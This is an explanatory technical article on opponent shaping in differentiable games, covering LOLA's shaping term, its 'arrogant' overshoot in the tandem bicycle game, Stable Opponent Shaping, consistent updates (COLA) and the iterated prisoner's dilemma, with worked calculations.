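# Arrogance in LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping: Convergence and Cooperation among Learning Agents

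## What does it mean to shape an opponent's learning, and what counts as a stable outcome?

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a rule for training several learning systems at once when their interests only partly coincide. Ordinary learners treat each other as fixed parts of the environment. A LOLA learner predicts how the other learner will change its strategy at the next training step, and adjusts its own strategy to steer that change in its own favour. Researchers call this opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other learner, friendly or hostile. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule and showed that two LOLA learners, each pursuing only its own reward, usually come to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas ordinary learners end up betraying each other.

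A year later, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) reported in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that in some games two LOLA learners push each other away from a solution and both finish worse off. They called this behaviour arrogant. Their remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), interpolates between LOLA and a less aggressive rule, LookAhead, to regain convergence guarantees.

Both rules are still reference points. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits LOLA with introducing opponent shaping and lists SOS among its refinements. It also notes that methods in this family require a player to know the other's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Newer methods try to do without some or all of that knowledge. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, for instance, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained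 one small language model to shape another through play alone.

### Games in which every player has its own loss

Training a single model usually means minimising its loss by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With several learners, each has its own loss, which depends on everybody's parameters. In a *differentiable game*, player i controls a list of real numbers θⁱ and tries to minimise its own loss Lⁱ(θ¹, …, θⁿ), where the superscripts number the players. The losses need only have continuous second derivatives. With a single player, this is ordinary minimisation. Examples with more players include two reinforcement learners in a shared environment and a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data while another learns to spot it.

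Write ∇ᵢ for the gradient with respect to player i's parameters. The *simultaneous gradient* ξ stacks up each player's gradient of its own loss:

ξ = (∇₁L¹, ∇₂L², …, ∇ₙLⁿ)

A *naive learner* performs gradient descent using its own component of ξ and treats the other players' parameters as fixed. If every player learns this way with the same step size α, their combined parameters θ update by θ ← θ − αξ.

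This looks like plain gradient descent, but it can fail even in a game with one parameter per player. Let player 1 control x and player 2 control y, with L¹ = xy and L² = −xy. (A change of variables turns this into matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.) Here ξ = (y, −x), so one step moves (x, y) to (x − αy, y + αx) and multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, players who start at (1, 0) move to (1, 0.1) on the first step, and after a hundred steps they are about 1.64 times as far from the origin as they began. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't stop it, because each player responds correctly to the other's current position while the other is also moving.

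### Why a Nash equilibrium can be a bad place to stop

A solution in game theory is usually a *Nash equilibrium*, a point at which no player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. Gradient methods use only local information, so the relevant version is the local Nash equilibrium, at which no player can lower its loss by making a small change to its own parameters.

Changing one sign gives both players the same loss, L¹ = L² = xy. Both losses are zero at the origin and stay zero if only one player moves, so the origin is a global Nash equilibrium. It is also a poor outcome, because if the players move together to (t, −t), each has a loss of −t², which decreases without bound as t grows.

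This does not depend on the tie at zero either. *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018), the master's thesis behind SOS, gives a variant with L¹ = x²/2 + 2xy and L² = y²/2 + 2xy. A player who moves away from the origin while the other stays there strictly increases their own loss. But at (t, −t) both losses equal −3t²/2, so both players still do better by moving together than by staying at the origin.

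Telling such points from good ones requires knowing how ξ changes nearby. The *game Hessian* H is the matrix of derivatives of ξ. For two players with one parameter each, its first row holds the derivatives of ∂L¹/∂x with respect to x and y, and its second row holds those of ∂L²/∂y. The rows come from different losses, so H need not be symmetric, unlike the Hessian of a single function. The diagonal blocks describe how each player's gradient changes with that player's own parameters. The *off-diagonal part* H_o keeps only the remaining blocks, which link different players, and the analysis below relies mostly on it.

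Three definitions from Letcher and colleagues rest on ξ and H:

- A *fixed point* is a point where ξ = 0, so that naive learners stop moving.
- A *stable fixed point* is a fixed point where H is positive semi-definite, meaning that vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every direction v.
- A *strict saddle* is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with negative real part.

If the players are displaced from the fixed point by a small v, the gradient becomes roughly Hv, so naive learners next move by −αHv. If vᵀHv is never negative, that move never has a component pointing further out along v. In the xy game, H has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues 1 and −1, with −1 in the direction (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle. A naive step multiplies the difference x − y by 1 + α and the sum x + y by 1 − α. Learners that start anywhere off the line x = y therefore move away from the origin towards lower losses,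 which is the right behaviour even though the origin is a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies shows why the definition requires H to be only positive *semi*-definite. In that game H has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so vᵀHv is zero for every v, and a naive step moves at right angles to the direction of the origin. Letcher and colleagues wanted the origin to count as a solution, and a strict inequality would have excluded it. The definition identifies points worth reaching but doesn't guarantee that a particular learning rule will reach them. In this game, naive learners spiral away from the origin.

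The convergence proofs for SOS also require H to be invertible at the fixed point. Without this condition, convergence to a chosen point can fail even with a single loss. L(x, y) = y² has a whole line of minima, and gradient descent started near one of them can converge to another. In his 2018 thesis, Letcher defined stable fixed points by requiring H to be positive semi-definite throughout a neighbourhood, which makes every such point a Nash equilibrium. The later paper, also from 2018, requires this only at the point itself, which admits more points but no longer guarantees that they are Nash equilibria. For example, with L¹ = x³ + xy and L² = −xy, the origin meets the later definition, yet player 1 can lower its loss alone by moving x below zero. Letcher called the concept imperfect, but it is practical because whether a point qualifies depends only on ξ and H, which gradient methods can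 compute.

### The three terms of the LOLA gradient

A naive player 1 lowers L¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA player 1 lowers its loss at the place where it expects player 2 to be one step later:

L¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), with Δθ² = −α∇₂L²(θ¹, θ²)

The predicted step Δθ² is a naive gradient descent step on player 2's own loss. It depends on θ¹ because player 2's gradient depends on player 1's behavior. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses, LOLA treats this step as a function of θ¹ and differentiates through it.

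For small steps a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the shifted loss with

L¹ + (∇₂L¹)ᵀΔθ²

The second part measures how far player 2's coming move helps or hurts player 1. Differentiating the sum with respect to θ¹, and applying the product rule to the second part, gives three terms:

∇₁L¹ + (∇₂₁L¹)ᵀΔθ² + (∇₁Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂L¹

Here ∇₂₁ means differentiating first by θ² and then by θ¹. The first term is player 1's *own gradient*, the only term a naive learner uses. The second is *anticipation*, which corrects that gradient for the parameters player 2 is about to move to. The third is *shaping*, which combines the effect of θ¹ on player 2's next step with the effect of that step on L¹, and so moves player 1 toward parameters that make player 2's step help player 1.

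Suppose again that L¹ = L² = xy, with x = 1, y = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Player 1's own gradient is y = 0.5. Player 2's predicted step is −αx = −0.1, which would bring y down to 0.4. Since y is the slope of player 1's loss, anticipating this step adds −0.1 to the gradient. Shaping adds another −0.1, because each extra unit of x makes player 2 lower y by a further 0.1, and each unit of decrease in y lowers player 1's loss by x = 1. The total is 0.3, so player 1 moves x from 1 to 0.97, while a naive learner would move it to 0.95.

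Player 2's calculation works the same way. Its own gradient is 1 and the two corrections are −0.05 each, so y goes from 0.5 to 0.41, compared with 0.40 under naive learning. The gap x − y widens from 0.5 to 0.56 under LOLA and to 0.55 under naive learning. Both losses fall without limit as this gap grows. The immediate loss is slightly higher under LOLA, about 0.398 against 0.380, but over a longer run LOLA reaches lower losses because its gap grows faster.

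For any number of players, Letcher and colleagues put all the adjusted gradients into one line:

LOLA = (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ

Players then move by θ ← θ − α·LOLA. I is the identity matrix, so Iξ is each player's gradient of their own loss. The term −αH_oξ is anticipation, since H_o describes how each player's gradient depends on the other players' parameters and −αξ is the steps they are about to take. The remaining term, χ, is shaping. With two players, its entry for player 1 is (∇₂₁L²)ᵀ∇₂L¹, which multiplies how player 2's gradient depends on θ¹ by how θ² affects player 1's loss. In the example above, ξ = (0.5, 1) while H_oξ and χ both equal (1, 0.5), so LOLA is (0.3, 0.9), as before.

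The two corrections also stop the outward spiral in matching pennies. At α = 0.1, a naive step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1.01, while a LOLA step multiplies it by 0.9704. But where ξ is zero, (I − αH_o)ξ vanishes while χ can be nonzero, which causes LOLA's trouble at fixed points.

Foerster and colleagues omitted the middle term, anticipation, from the 2017 version of the rule because they wanted LOLA to focus on steering the other player's learning. They left the effect of including it to future work. They also wrote the rule in terms of rewards to maximise, which flips the signs. In the xy example, their version would give player 1 a gradient of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Letcher and colleagues restored the term, and SOS depends on it. In the repeated games that both groups tested, the omission seems to matter little, since Letcher found that results for LOLA with the term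 were virtually identical to those published without it.

LOLA's corrections already contain the step size α as a factor, and the update multiplies them by α again, so LOLA is almost indistinguishable from naive learning when α is very small. Practitioners can avoid this by assuming that the opponent takes a larger step than it really does. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call this assumed step size the look-ahead rate. They also distinguish the Taylor version of LOLA, derived above, from an exact version that differentiates the shifted loss directly. The two versions generally differ, but they coincide for xy because the loss is linear in each player's parameter.

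### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test for all these rules is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners each choose to cooperate with the other by keeping silent, or to defect by betraying them. In the version in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, each prisoner serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Defecting shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and serve two years each, when they would have served one if both had cooperated.

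Repetition changes the incentives, because players can now respond to what happened before. In the *iterated* prisoner's dilemma the rounds go on indefinitely and a discount factor γ makes later rounds count for less; the LOLA and SOS experiments use γ = 0.96. Each player remembers only the previous round. That is a milder restriction than it sounds, since William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against an opponent with a one-step memory. Such a player's whole strategy comes down to five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round:

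| Last round (own move, other's move) | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| None (opening move) | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0 | 1 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 |

A squashing function turns any real number into a probability, so this is a differentiable game with five parameters per player and a ten-by-ten Hessian. An exact formula for the expected discounted loss lets researchers compute LOLA's derivatives without sampling play.

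The two strategies in the table are both Nash equilibria when both players use them. Rescaled to a per-round figure, each player's loss is 2 when both always defect and 1 when both play *tit-for-tat*, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move. A player facing tit-for-tat could defect once and go back to cooperating, for a loss of 0, then 3, then 1 in every later round. At γ = 0.96 that averages about 1.04, and defecting for good averages 1.92. Both are worse than the loss of 1 from continued cooperation, but both would be better if γ were below one half.

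A learning rule can reach either equilibrium. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.98 per round for pairs of naive learners, which is close to permanent defection, and 1.06 for pairs of LOLA learners, whose strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. Designers had written such reciprocity into earlier programs, but here it emerged from two learners each minimising its own loss. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) presented the result as a small step towards agents that model other minds.

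## Why does LOLA push players away from a solution they have already reached?

Naive learners stop at a fixed point, but LOLA learners usually keep going. With ξ = 0, only the shaping term of the LOLA gradient remains:

LOLA = (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ = −αχ

Players move by −α times this quantity, so one step takes them from θ to θ + α²χ. They stay at θ only if χ is zero.

With two players, player 1's entry of χ is the product (∇₂₁L²)ᵀ∇₂L¹. A fixed point requires ∇₁L¹ = 0 and ∇₂L² = 0. These conditions restrict only how each player's parameters affect its own loss, so neither factor of χ has to be zero. Player 1 may have nothing left to gain from adjusting its own parameters while its loss still depends strongly on player 2's. Letcher and colleagues conclude that LOLA does not, in general, preserve fixed points, including those that are Nash equilibria.

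Leaving a Nash equilibrium isn't always a mistake. Letcher gives a variant of matching pennies in which two LOLA players leave the fixed point and both end up with lower losses. To show that LOLA can do harm, he and his colleagues needed a game in which both players end up worse off.

### The tandem game

Their example is a tandem bicycle whose two riders face opposite directions. Player 1 puts a force x into the pedals and player 2 a force y, with negative numbers for pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if one rider pedals forwards about as hard as the other pedals backwards, so both pay a penalty of (x + y)². But pedalling forwards is easier, so each rider also gets a bonus proportional to their own force:

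L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x
L² = (x + y)² − 2y

The total is s = x + y. Each rider's gradient of their own loss is 2(s − 1), so the fixed points form the line s = 1. Every entry of the game Hessian H is 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. H is therefore positive semi-definite everywhere, and every point on the line is a stable fixed point. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the line, where one rider adds what the other takes away. Every point on the line is also a Nash equilibrium, because for a given y, player 1's loss is a parabola in x with its minimum at x = 1 − y.

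The two losses on the line are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which sum to zero, and both are zero at (0.5, 0.5). Naive learners converge to the line, and at α = 0.1 each step reduces their distance from it by 40%.

Increasing x by one unit raises player 2's gradient by 2, and player 1's loss rises with y at the rate 2s. Player 1's shaping term is the product of the two, 4s. Player 2's is the same by symmetry, so χ = (4s, 4s). The game's stable fixed points lie on the line s = 1, where χ = (4, 4), so two LOLA riders cannot stay at any of them.

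Suppose the riders start at (0.5, 0.5) with α = 0.1. The LOLA gradient is −0.1 × 4 = −0.4 for each rider, so each moves from 0.5 to 0.54. The total is now 1.08, and both losses have risen from 0 to 1.08² − 1.08, or about 0.086. The losses reach about 0.16 after the second step and about 0.41 after the tenth.

The increase does level off. Away from the line, the own gradient and anticipation come back into play, and each rider's full LOLA gradient is

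2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)]

This is zero when

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

At α = 0.1 the total comes to 4/3, so riders who start at (0.5, 0.5) end up at 2/3 each, with a loss of 4/9. At that point each rider's own gradient is about 0.67, which alone would make the rider ease off. The anticipation term adds −0.13 and the shaping term −0.53, so the three cancel.

Riders who start with different forces do no better. The two entries of the LOLA gradient are equal, so the riders always change their forces by the same amount and the difference x − y never changes. The same is true of naive learners. So from any starting point, both LOLA riders, including the one who started with the advantage, finish with a loss exactly 4/9 higher than under naive learning. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times at this step size from random starting points near the origin. LOLA's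 losses averaged 4/9, matching the formula, and SOS's averaged 0.

The example first appeared in Letcher's thesis as the "humility game", with losses (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y. Its Nash equilibria lie on the line x + y = 10. At α = 0.05, LOLA players who start with equal parameters converge to about 5.28 each, where each has a loss of about 3, compared with 0 at (5, 5). Dividing the parameters by 10 and the losses by 50 gives the tandem game, with half the step size. The two games therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

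The overshoot doesn't come from the Taylor approximation in LOLA either. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, reworked the tandem game using the exact version of the rule. The resting line becomes

x + y = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)²

where η is the look-ahead rate. At η = 0.1 the total is 1.3125, only slightly less than 4/3, and the average loss is about 0.41.

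### Why each rider pedals harder

Player 1's reasoning at (0.5, 0.5) is roughly this: if I pedal harder, you will ease off, and that will help me.

Suppose player 1 raises x by a small amount h. If y stays the same, player 1's loss rises by only h², because x was already at its best value. The increase also changes player 2's gradient from 0 to 2h, and at α = 0.1 a naive player 2 would respond by lowering y by 0.2h. Player 1's loss falls by about 2 per unit decrease in y, so the expected reduction is about 0.4h. For small h, this is much larger than the h² increase.

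Player 1 actually takes a step of h = 0.04, which by this reasoning should reduce its loss from 0 to about −0.015. But player 2 has made the same calculation, so both raise their force by 0.04, neither eases off, and both losses rise to 0.086.

The riders also don't correct this mistake as they go on. On the resting line at s = 4/3, each still predicts that the other will reduce their force by about 0.067 at the next step. Neither does, but each keeps pedalling at a level that would make sense only if the other did. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour arrogant because each rider tries to enforce compliance by accelerating. Willi and colleagues later described it as a player's assumption that it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt to being shaped itself. They also proved that stable fixed points can be lost even when the players' predictions about each other are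 mutually consistent.

The push benefits a LOLA player whose opponent really is naive. If player 1 uses LOLA at α = 0.1 and player 2 is a naive learner, the total force settles at 1.125, but the individual forces keep changing. Player 1 adds 0.025 at every step and player 2 removes 0.025, so player 1's loss falls by 0.05 a step for as long as the game lasts, while player 2's loss rises. Self-play harms both players because each waits for the other to give way.

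At the stable fixed points, the riders are already pedalling too hard. The average of their two losses is s² − s, which is lowest at s = 1/2, where it is −1/4. Hutter's formula for total welfare, the negative of the summed losses, also peaks at s = 1/2, though its constant is printed as 1/8 and should be 1/2. The riders go past this optimum because each collects the whole bonus for their own extra force but bears only half of the penalty. Both would gain if both eased off a little, but LOLA makes them pedal harder.

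### Does a different step size help?

Letcher and colleagues state that LOLA can only converge to worse outcomes in this game, whatever the value of α. Their argument relies on the inequality (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) > 1, which holds only for positive α below 1/4, not for all α > 0 as they say. The denominator is zero at α = 1/4 and negative above it. At α = 0.3, for example, the resting line is x + y = −2. At α = 1 it is x + y = 1/3, where the average loss is −2/9, better than at the stable fixed points.

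The conclusion survives, though, because the riders never reach those lines. Each step changes s by −2α times the LOLA gradient, and this multiplies the distance from the resting line by

1 − 4α(1 − 4α)

For α between 0 and 1/4, the factor is less than 1 and the riders converge to the line. Above 1/4, it is greater than 1 and they move away from the line unless they started exactly on it. The factor is 1.24 at α = 0.3 and 13 at α = 1. At α = 1/4, there is no resting line, and the total grows by 0.5 at every step. So LOLA either converges to something worse or doesn't converge, while naive learners reach s = 1 at any step size below 1/2.

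Making α small reduces the harm. It also slows the learning, as these figures calculated from the formulas above show:

| Step size α | Resting value of x + y | Extra loss per rider | Steps to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 1,154 |
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.021 | 118 |
| 0.05 | 1.125 | 0.141 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1.333 | 0.444 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 0.25 and above | never reached | grows without limit | – |

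For small α, LOLA's extra loss compared with naive learning from the same start is about 2α, and learning takes about 1.15/α steps. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the extra loss ten times smaller but learning ten times slower, which is why Letcher and colleagues reject very small step sizes.

Slowness alone is a weak objection, since naive learning also slows down as α shrinks. A player could also avoid it by shrinking only the look-ahead rate and keeping a normal step size. In the tandem game, the resting line depends only on the look-ahead rate, so riders with a look-ahead rate of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1 would settle quickly and close to the correct line. But they would be almost naive learners, and would lose the cooperation that makes LOLA worth using.

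In practice, there is pressure to use a larger look-ahead rate. Letcher suggests a rate of, say, 1 when step sizes are very small, and he and his colleagues ran their prisoner's dilemma experiments at α = 1. In the tandem game, a look-ahead rate of 1/4 or more makes two LOLA players diverge at any step size. The two games have different losses, so a rate that is too large for one may suit the other, and a player who doesn't know in advance which kind of game it is playing has no safe default.

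The same trade-off appears outside the tandem game. Near a stable fixed point where H is invertible, ξ is approximately H times the displacement from that point. Setting the LOLA gradient to zero then gives a displacement of about αH⁻¹χ. This error and the strength of shaping relative to each player's own gradient are both proportional to α.

### Games in which LOLA stays put

At a fixed point, χ always vanishes in two-player constant-sum games, where one player gains whatever the other loses, and in fully cooperative games, where all players have the same loss.

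In a two-player constant-sum game, L¹ is a constant minus L², so ∇₂L¹ = −∇₂L². At a fixed point ∇₂L² is zero, so ∇₂L¹ is zero too. A small move by player 2 then has no first-order effect on player 1's loss, and player 1 has nothing to gain by inducing one. The same holds in a fully cooperative game, where ∇₂L¹ = ∇₂L². Letcher proves the general formulas for the shaping term, χ = −H_oᵀξ in the constant-sum case and χ = H_oξ in the cooperative case. Both multiply the gradient ξ by a matrix, so χ is zero wherever ξ is zero.

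A small change to the tandem game stops LOLA from pushing the riders away from the solution. If both riders get the bonus for both forces, each has the loss (x + y)² − 2x − 2y. Player 1's loss has changed only by −2y, a term player 1 cannot control, and the change for player 2 is the mirror image. The gradient ξ and the Hessian H are the same as before, so naive learners behave identically in the two games, but LOLA learners do not. Player 1's loss now changes with y at the rate 2(s − 1) instead of 2s. The new rate is zero on the line s = 1, so LOLA learners on this line stay there. If they start elsewhere with α = 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the line where they settle by 0.76, as in the original game, but that line is now s = 1 instead of s = 4/3.

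Letcher also proves that LOLA converges to stable fixed points in both cooperative and constant-sum games, provided that the players start close enough, α is small enough and H is invertible there. In the cooperative case, the LOLA gradient reduces to (I − 2αH_o)ξ, which is the LookAhead gradient with α doubled inside the bracket, so his convergence proof for LookAhead carries over. The constant-sum case needs a separate proof. In these games, LOLA coincides with Symplectic Gradient Adjustment, a rule designed to counter the circling of naive learners.

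Matching pennies illustrates what the constant-sum proof has to establish. Close to a fixed point, each learning step multiplies the players' displacement by I − αG for some matrix G, and for small α the displacement shrinks if every eigenvalue of G has a positive real part. For naive learners in matching pennies, the eigenvalues are i and −i, whose real part is zero, so the players spiral outwards. For LOLA, the eigenvalues are 2α + i and 2α − i, with anticipation and shaping each contributing α to the real part. The shaping term therefore helps keep the players at the fixed point in this game, although it drives them away from their solution in the tandem game.

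The original formulation of generative adversarial networks is a two-player constant-sum game, so the exception has some practical relevance. When Letcher and colleagues trained such networks to reproduce a mixture of Gaussian distributions, they noticed that LOLA often moved away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while SOS stayed stable. They suggested that LOLA was still trying to exploit the other network's learning. But if the two networks' losses were exactly opposed, shaping would fade out near a fixed point, and the drift would need another cause, such as too large a step size. They mention the drift in an appendix without showing the runs, so it is weak evidence that arrogance occurs in large networks.

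The constant-sum exception also holds only for two players, because with three or more, a constant total no longer means that any two players have opposite interests. For example, if the original tandem game gains a spectator whose parameter affects no one's loss and whose own loss is −(L¹ + L²), the three losses sum to zero. The riders' updates don't change, so they still overshoot to 4/3.

A player could rely on these results only if it knew what kind of game it was in. Letcher thinks players almost never know this in reinforcement learning, where they see losses only at their current parameters. He argues that even a large sample of losses would not let them tell with high probability that a game is constant-sum or cooperative.

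## Is the fault that LOLA assumes a naive opponent, or that it expects an instant reply?

A LOLA player chooses its step by predicting the other player's step as Δθ² = −α∇₂L²(θ¹, θ²). In self-play, this prediction makes two mistakes. The naivety assumption is that player 2 follows its plain gradient, when player 2 is also using LOLA. The instant-reply assumption is that player 2 evaluates that gradient at the θ¹ player 1 is about to choose. Because the players move at the same time, player 2 can react only to player 1's current θ¹. Letcher blamed both assumptions in his thesis.

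If the fault is that LOLA assumes a naive opponent, a LOLA player needs a better model of its opponent and can go on shaping. But if the fault is that LOLA expects an instant reply, the shaping term itself is suspect, since it exists only because the opponent's predicted step depends on the player's own choice.

### When the other rider really is naive

We can test the naivety assumption by making it true, with a LOLA rider and a naive rider on the tandem at (0.5, 0.5) and α = 0.1. Letcher and colleagues don't work out this match-up, but the figures here are calculated from their update formulas.

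The LOLA rider starts by raising x from 0.5 to 0.54, expecting the naive rider to lower y by 0.008 in the same step. The naive rider's gradient is zero at this point, so y stays at 0.5 and the LOLA rider's loss rises from 0 to 0.0016. On the second step, the naive rider reacts to the new x and lowers y by the full 0.008 that the LOLA rider expected one step earlier. The LOLA rider raises x again in the same step, and its loss drops to about −0.011.

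Letcher made a similar point about the general case. The opponent cannot see a player's new parameters until the next step, but if the opponent's parameters change little in between, a plan for an instant reply also works fairly well for the delayed one. He thought this mostly happened in practice.

When a LOLA rider is paired with a naive one, the total force settles at 1.125 while the LOLA rider keeps pushing harder and the naive rider keeps giving way. In general, this total is (1 − α)/(1 − 2α), and each step removes 32% of the remaining distance to it. After a hundred steps, the LOLA rider's force is about 3.05 and the naive rider's is about −1.92. So the riders leave the stable fixed points even when LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is true, and for the LOLA rider this is not a mistake.

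The same calculation for every pairing, again after a hundred steps from (0.5, 0.5), gives a rider these losses:

| Rider's own rule | Other rider is naive | Other rider uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 5.11 |
| LOLA | −4.83 | 0.44 |

LOLA gives a rider the lower loss whichever rule the other rider uses. But if both riders choose LOLA, each gets a loss of 0.44, when they could have had 0. The choice between learning rules is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a rider could make the harmful choice, LOLA, without holding any false belief.

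### Modelling the other player as a LOLA learner

The opposite test keeps both players on the same learning rule and makes their predictions of each other more accurate. An ordinary LOLA player predicts that its opponent will take a naive step, a second-order player predicts an ordinary LOLA step, a third-order player predicts a second-order step, and so on.

Letcher tried second-order players in his humility game, the rescaled version of the tandem game, at α = 0.05. They settle at 5.23 each, with a loss of 2.44, while ordinary LOLA players settle at 5.28, with a loss of 2.93. The loss at the symmetric stable fixed point is 0, so the better opponent model removes only about a sixth of the excess loss.

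Raising the order further doesn't help. Continuing Letcher's recursion indefinitely brings the players to about 5.24 each and a loss of 2.49, slightly worse than at second order. In self-play, players of every finite order are also wrong about their opponents, each believing, as Letcher put it, that it is smarter than its competitor. A second-order player, for example, assumes a first-order opponent but faces another second-order one.

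In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a more accurate model of the opponent led to higher losses. Foerster and colleagues paired different kinds of learner and measured the average loss per round. A LOLA player facing a naive one was right about its opponent's rule and lost 1.28, while the naive player lost 1.54. When a second-order player faced an ordinary LOLA player, the opponent it expects, the second-order player lost 1.17 and the other lost 1.14. Losses were lowest, at 1.04 each, when two LOLA players met, both wrong about each other. So a false belief about the opponent's rule is not harmful in itself, because its effect depends on which way it pushes the player, and in the prisoner's dilemma it pushes towards reciprocity.

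### Updates that agree with each other

Letcher's ladder leaves open whether the trouble would disappear if both players were exactly right about each other. Willi and colleagues set out to answer this with *COLA*, short for Consistent LOLA. They looked for a pair of update functions, f₁ and f₂, which take both players' current parameters and return each player's next step. The pair is *consistent* if it satisfies

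f₁(θ¹, θ²) = −α∇₁[L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂(θ¹, θ²))]

f₂(θ¹, θ²) = −α∇₂[L²(θ¹ + f₁(θ¹, θ²), θ²)]

As in LOLA, each player differentiates through the other's predicted step, but that prediction now matches the step the other actually takes. Consistency therefore removes the naivety assumption but keeps the instant-reply assumption.

If the sequence of higher-order updates converges, its limit is consistent, under mild conditions on the derivatives. But it doesn't always converge. In the tandem game at α = 1, Willi and colleagues show that the nth-order step is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y) for each rider, so the first term doubles with every order. COLA avoids this sequence by representing f₁ and f₂ with two small neural networks, which it trains to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equations at randomly sampled parameters.

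The tandem game is simple enough to solve by hand. At α = 1, Willi and colleagues give two consistent solutions, in which both riders change their force by the same amount:

- −½(x + y − 2)
- −2(x + y + 1)

All the stable fixed points lie on the line x + y = 1. There, each rider adds 0.5 under the first formula and subtracts 4 under the second, so neither formula keeps the riders at any stable fixed point. Modelling each other correctly is therefore not enough to make players stay at such points.

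Willi and colleagues used the second formula as their counterexample. It is enough for the proof but an odd model of behaviour, because each step triples the riders' distance from the line x + y = −1 and carries them to the other side, so they never settle. The first formula is more informative. It takes the riders to x + y = 2 in one step and keeps them there, where each has a loss 2 higher than under naive learning. COLA's networks seem to have learned something close to this formula. At α = 1 their updates pointed in nearly the same direction as LOLA's, whereas the second formula mostly points the opposite way.

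For other step sizes, the general solution in the paper's appendix also has one version that settles. Its resting line works out as

x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2

Each rider's loss there is exactly 2α higher than under naive learning from the same start. The next table compares it with the exact version of LOLA, which matches the definition of consistency better than the Taylor version. All figures are calculated from the published formulas.

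| α | LOLA: x + y at rest | LOLA: extra loss per rider | Consistent: x + y at rest | Consistent: extra loss per rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.021 | 0.021 | 1.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 1.123 | 0.139 | 1.092 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 1.313 | 0.410 | 1.171 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 2.111 | 2.346 | 1.306 | 0.400 |
| 1 | never reached | grows without limit | 2 | 2 |

When each rider models the other accurately, the damage halves at α = 0.1 but barely changes at α = 0.01. With small steps, a LOLA rider responds to a small change by the other almost exactly as a naive rider would. The naivety assumption is therefore nearly correct about that response, yet the riders still overshoot by nearly the same amount. The harm that remains at small step sizes must have another source.

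At the resting point for α = 0.1, neither consistent rider is moving, and each correctly predicts that the other won't move. Neither eases off because each expects that if it reduced its force by one unit, the other would instantly add 0.146. At x + y = 1.171, this expected response exactly cancels the rider's own gradient, which would otherwise make it ease off. The expectation is wrong only about timing, since the other rider would add that 0.146 one step later.

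Willi and colleagues also proved a more general result for the tandem game. For any α > 0, no consistent pair of linear updates preserves more than one of the infinitely many stable fixed points. Suppose a pair did preserve two. Both updates would then have to vanish on the whole line, so they would take the form a(x + y − 1) and a′(x + y − 1). Putting these into the first consistency equation gives two conditions:

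a = −2α(1 + a′)²

a = −2α(1 + a′ + a′²)

Both can hold only if a′ is zero, and then player 2 never moves, which violates the second consistency equation. The proof covers linear updates in one game. A consistent pair of nonlinear updates might do better, and the paper leaves open whether consistent updates exist in every game.

The experiments match the algebra. At α = 0.1, the average squared mismatch was 0.08 for LOLA and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for COLA, so the trained COLA networks were effectively consistent. Riders using them still converged away from the stable fixed points, close to where eighth-order LOLA riders did.

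Consistency did help players converge at larger step sizes. COLA riders converged at a look-ahead rate of 0.8, where LOLA riders did not. In the game with losses xy and −xy, at α = 1, a LOLA step doubles the squared distance from the solution, while a consistent linear step cuts it to two ninths. But a better model of the opponent doesn't make the players converge to the right point.

Willi and colleagues showed that the series expansion of Competitive Gradient Descent (CGD), a rule that Schäfer and Anandkumar published in 2019, reproduces higher-order LookAhead, which has no shaping term at any order. Schäfer and Anandkumar had claimed that it reproduces higher-order LOLA. That claim would have supported blaming the assumption of a naive opponent. CGD multiplies the simultaneous gradient ξ by a matrix, so players who use it stay at every fixed point. If its expansion matched higher-order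 LOLA, then LOLA would also preserve fixed points in the limit of infinite order, where the opponent is no longer assumed to be naive.

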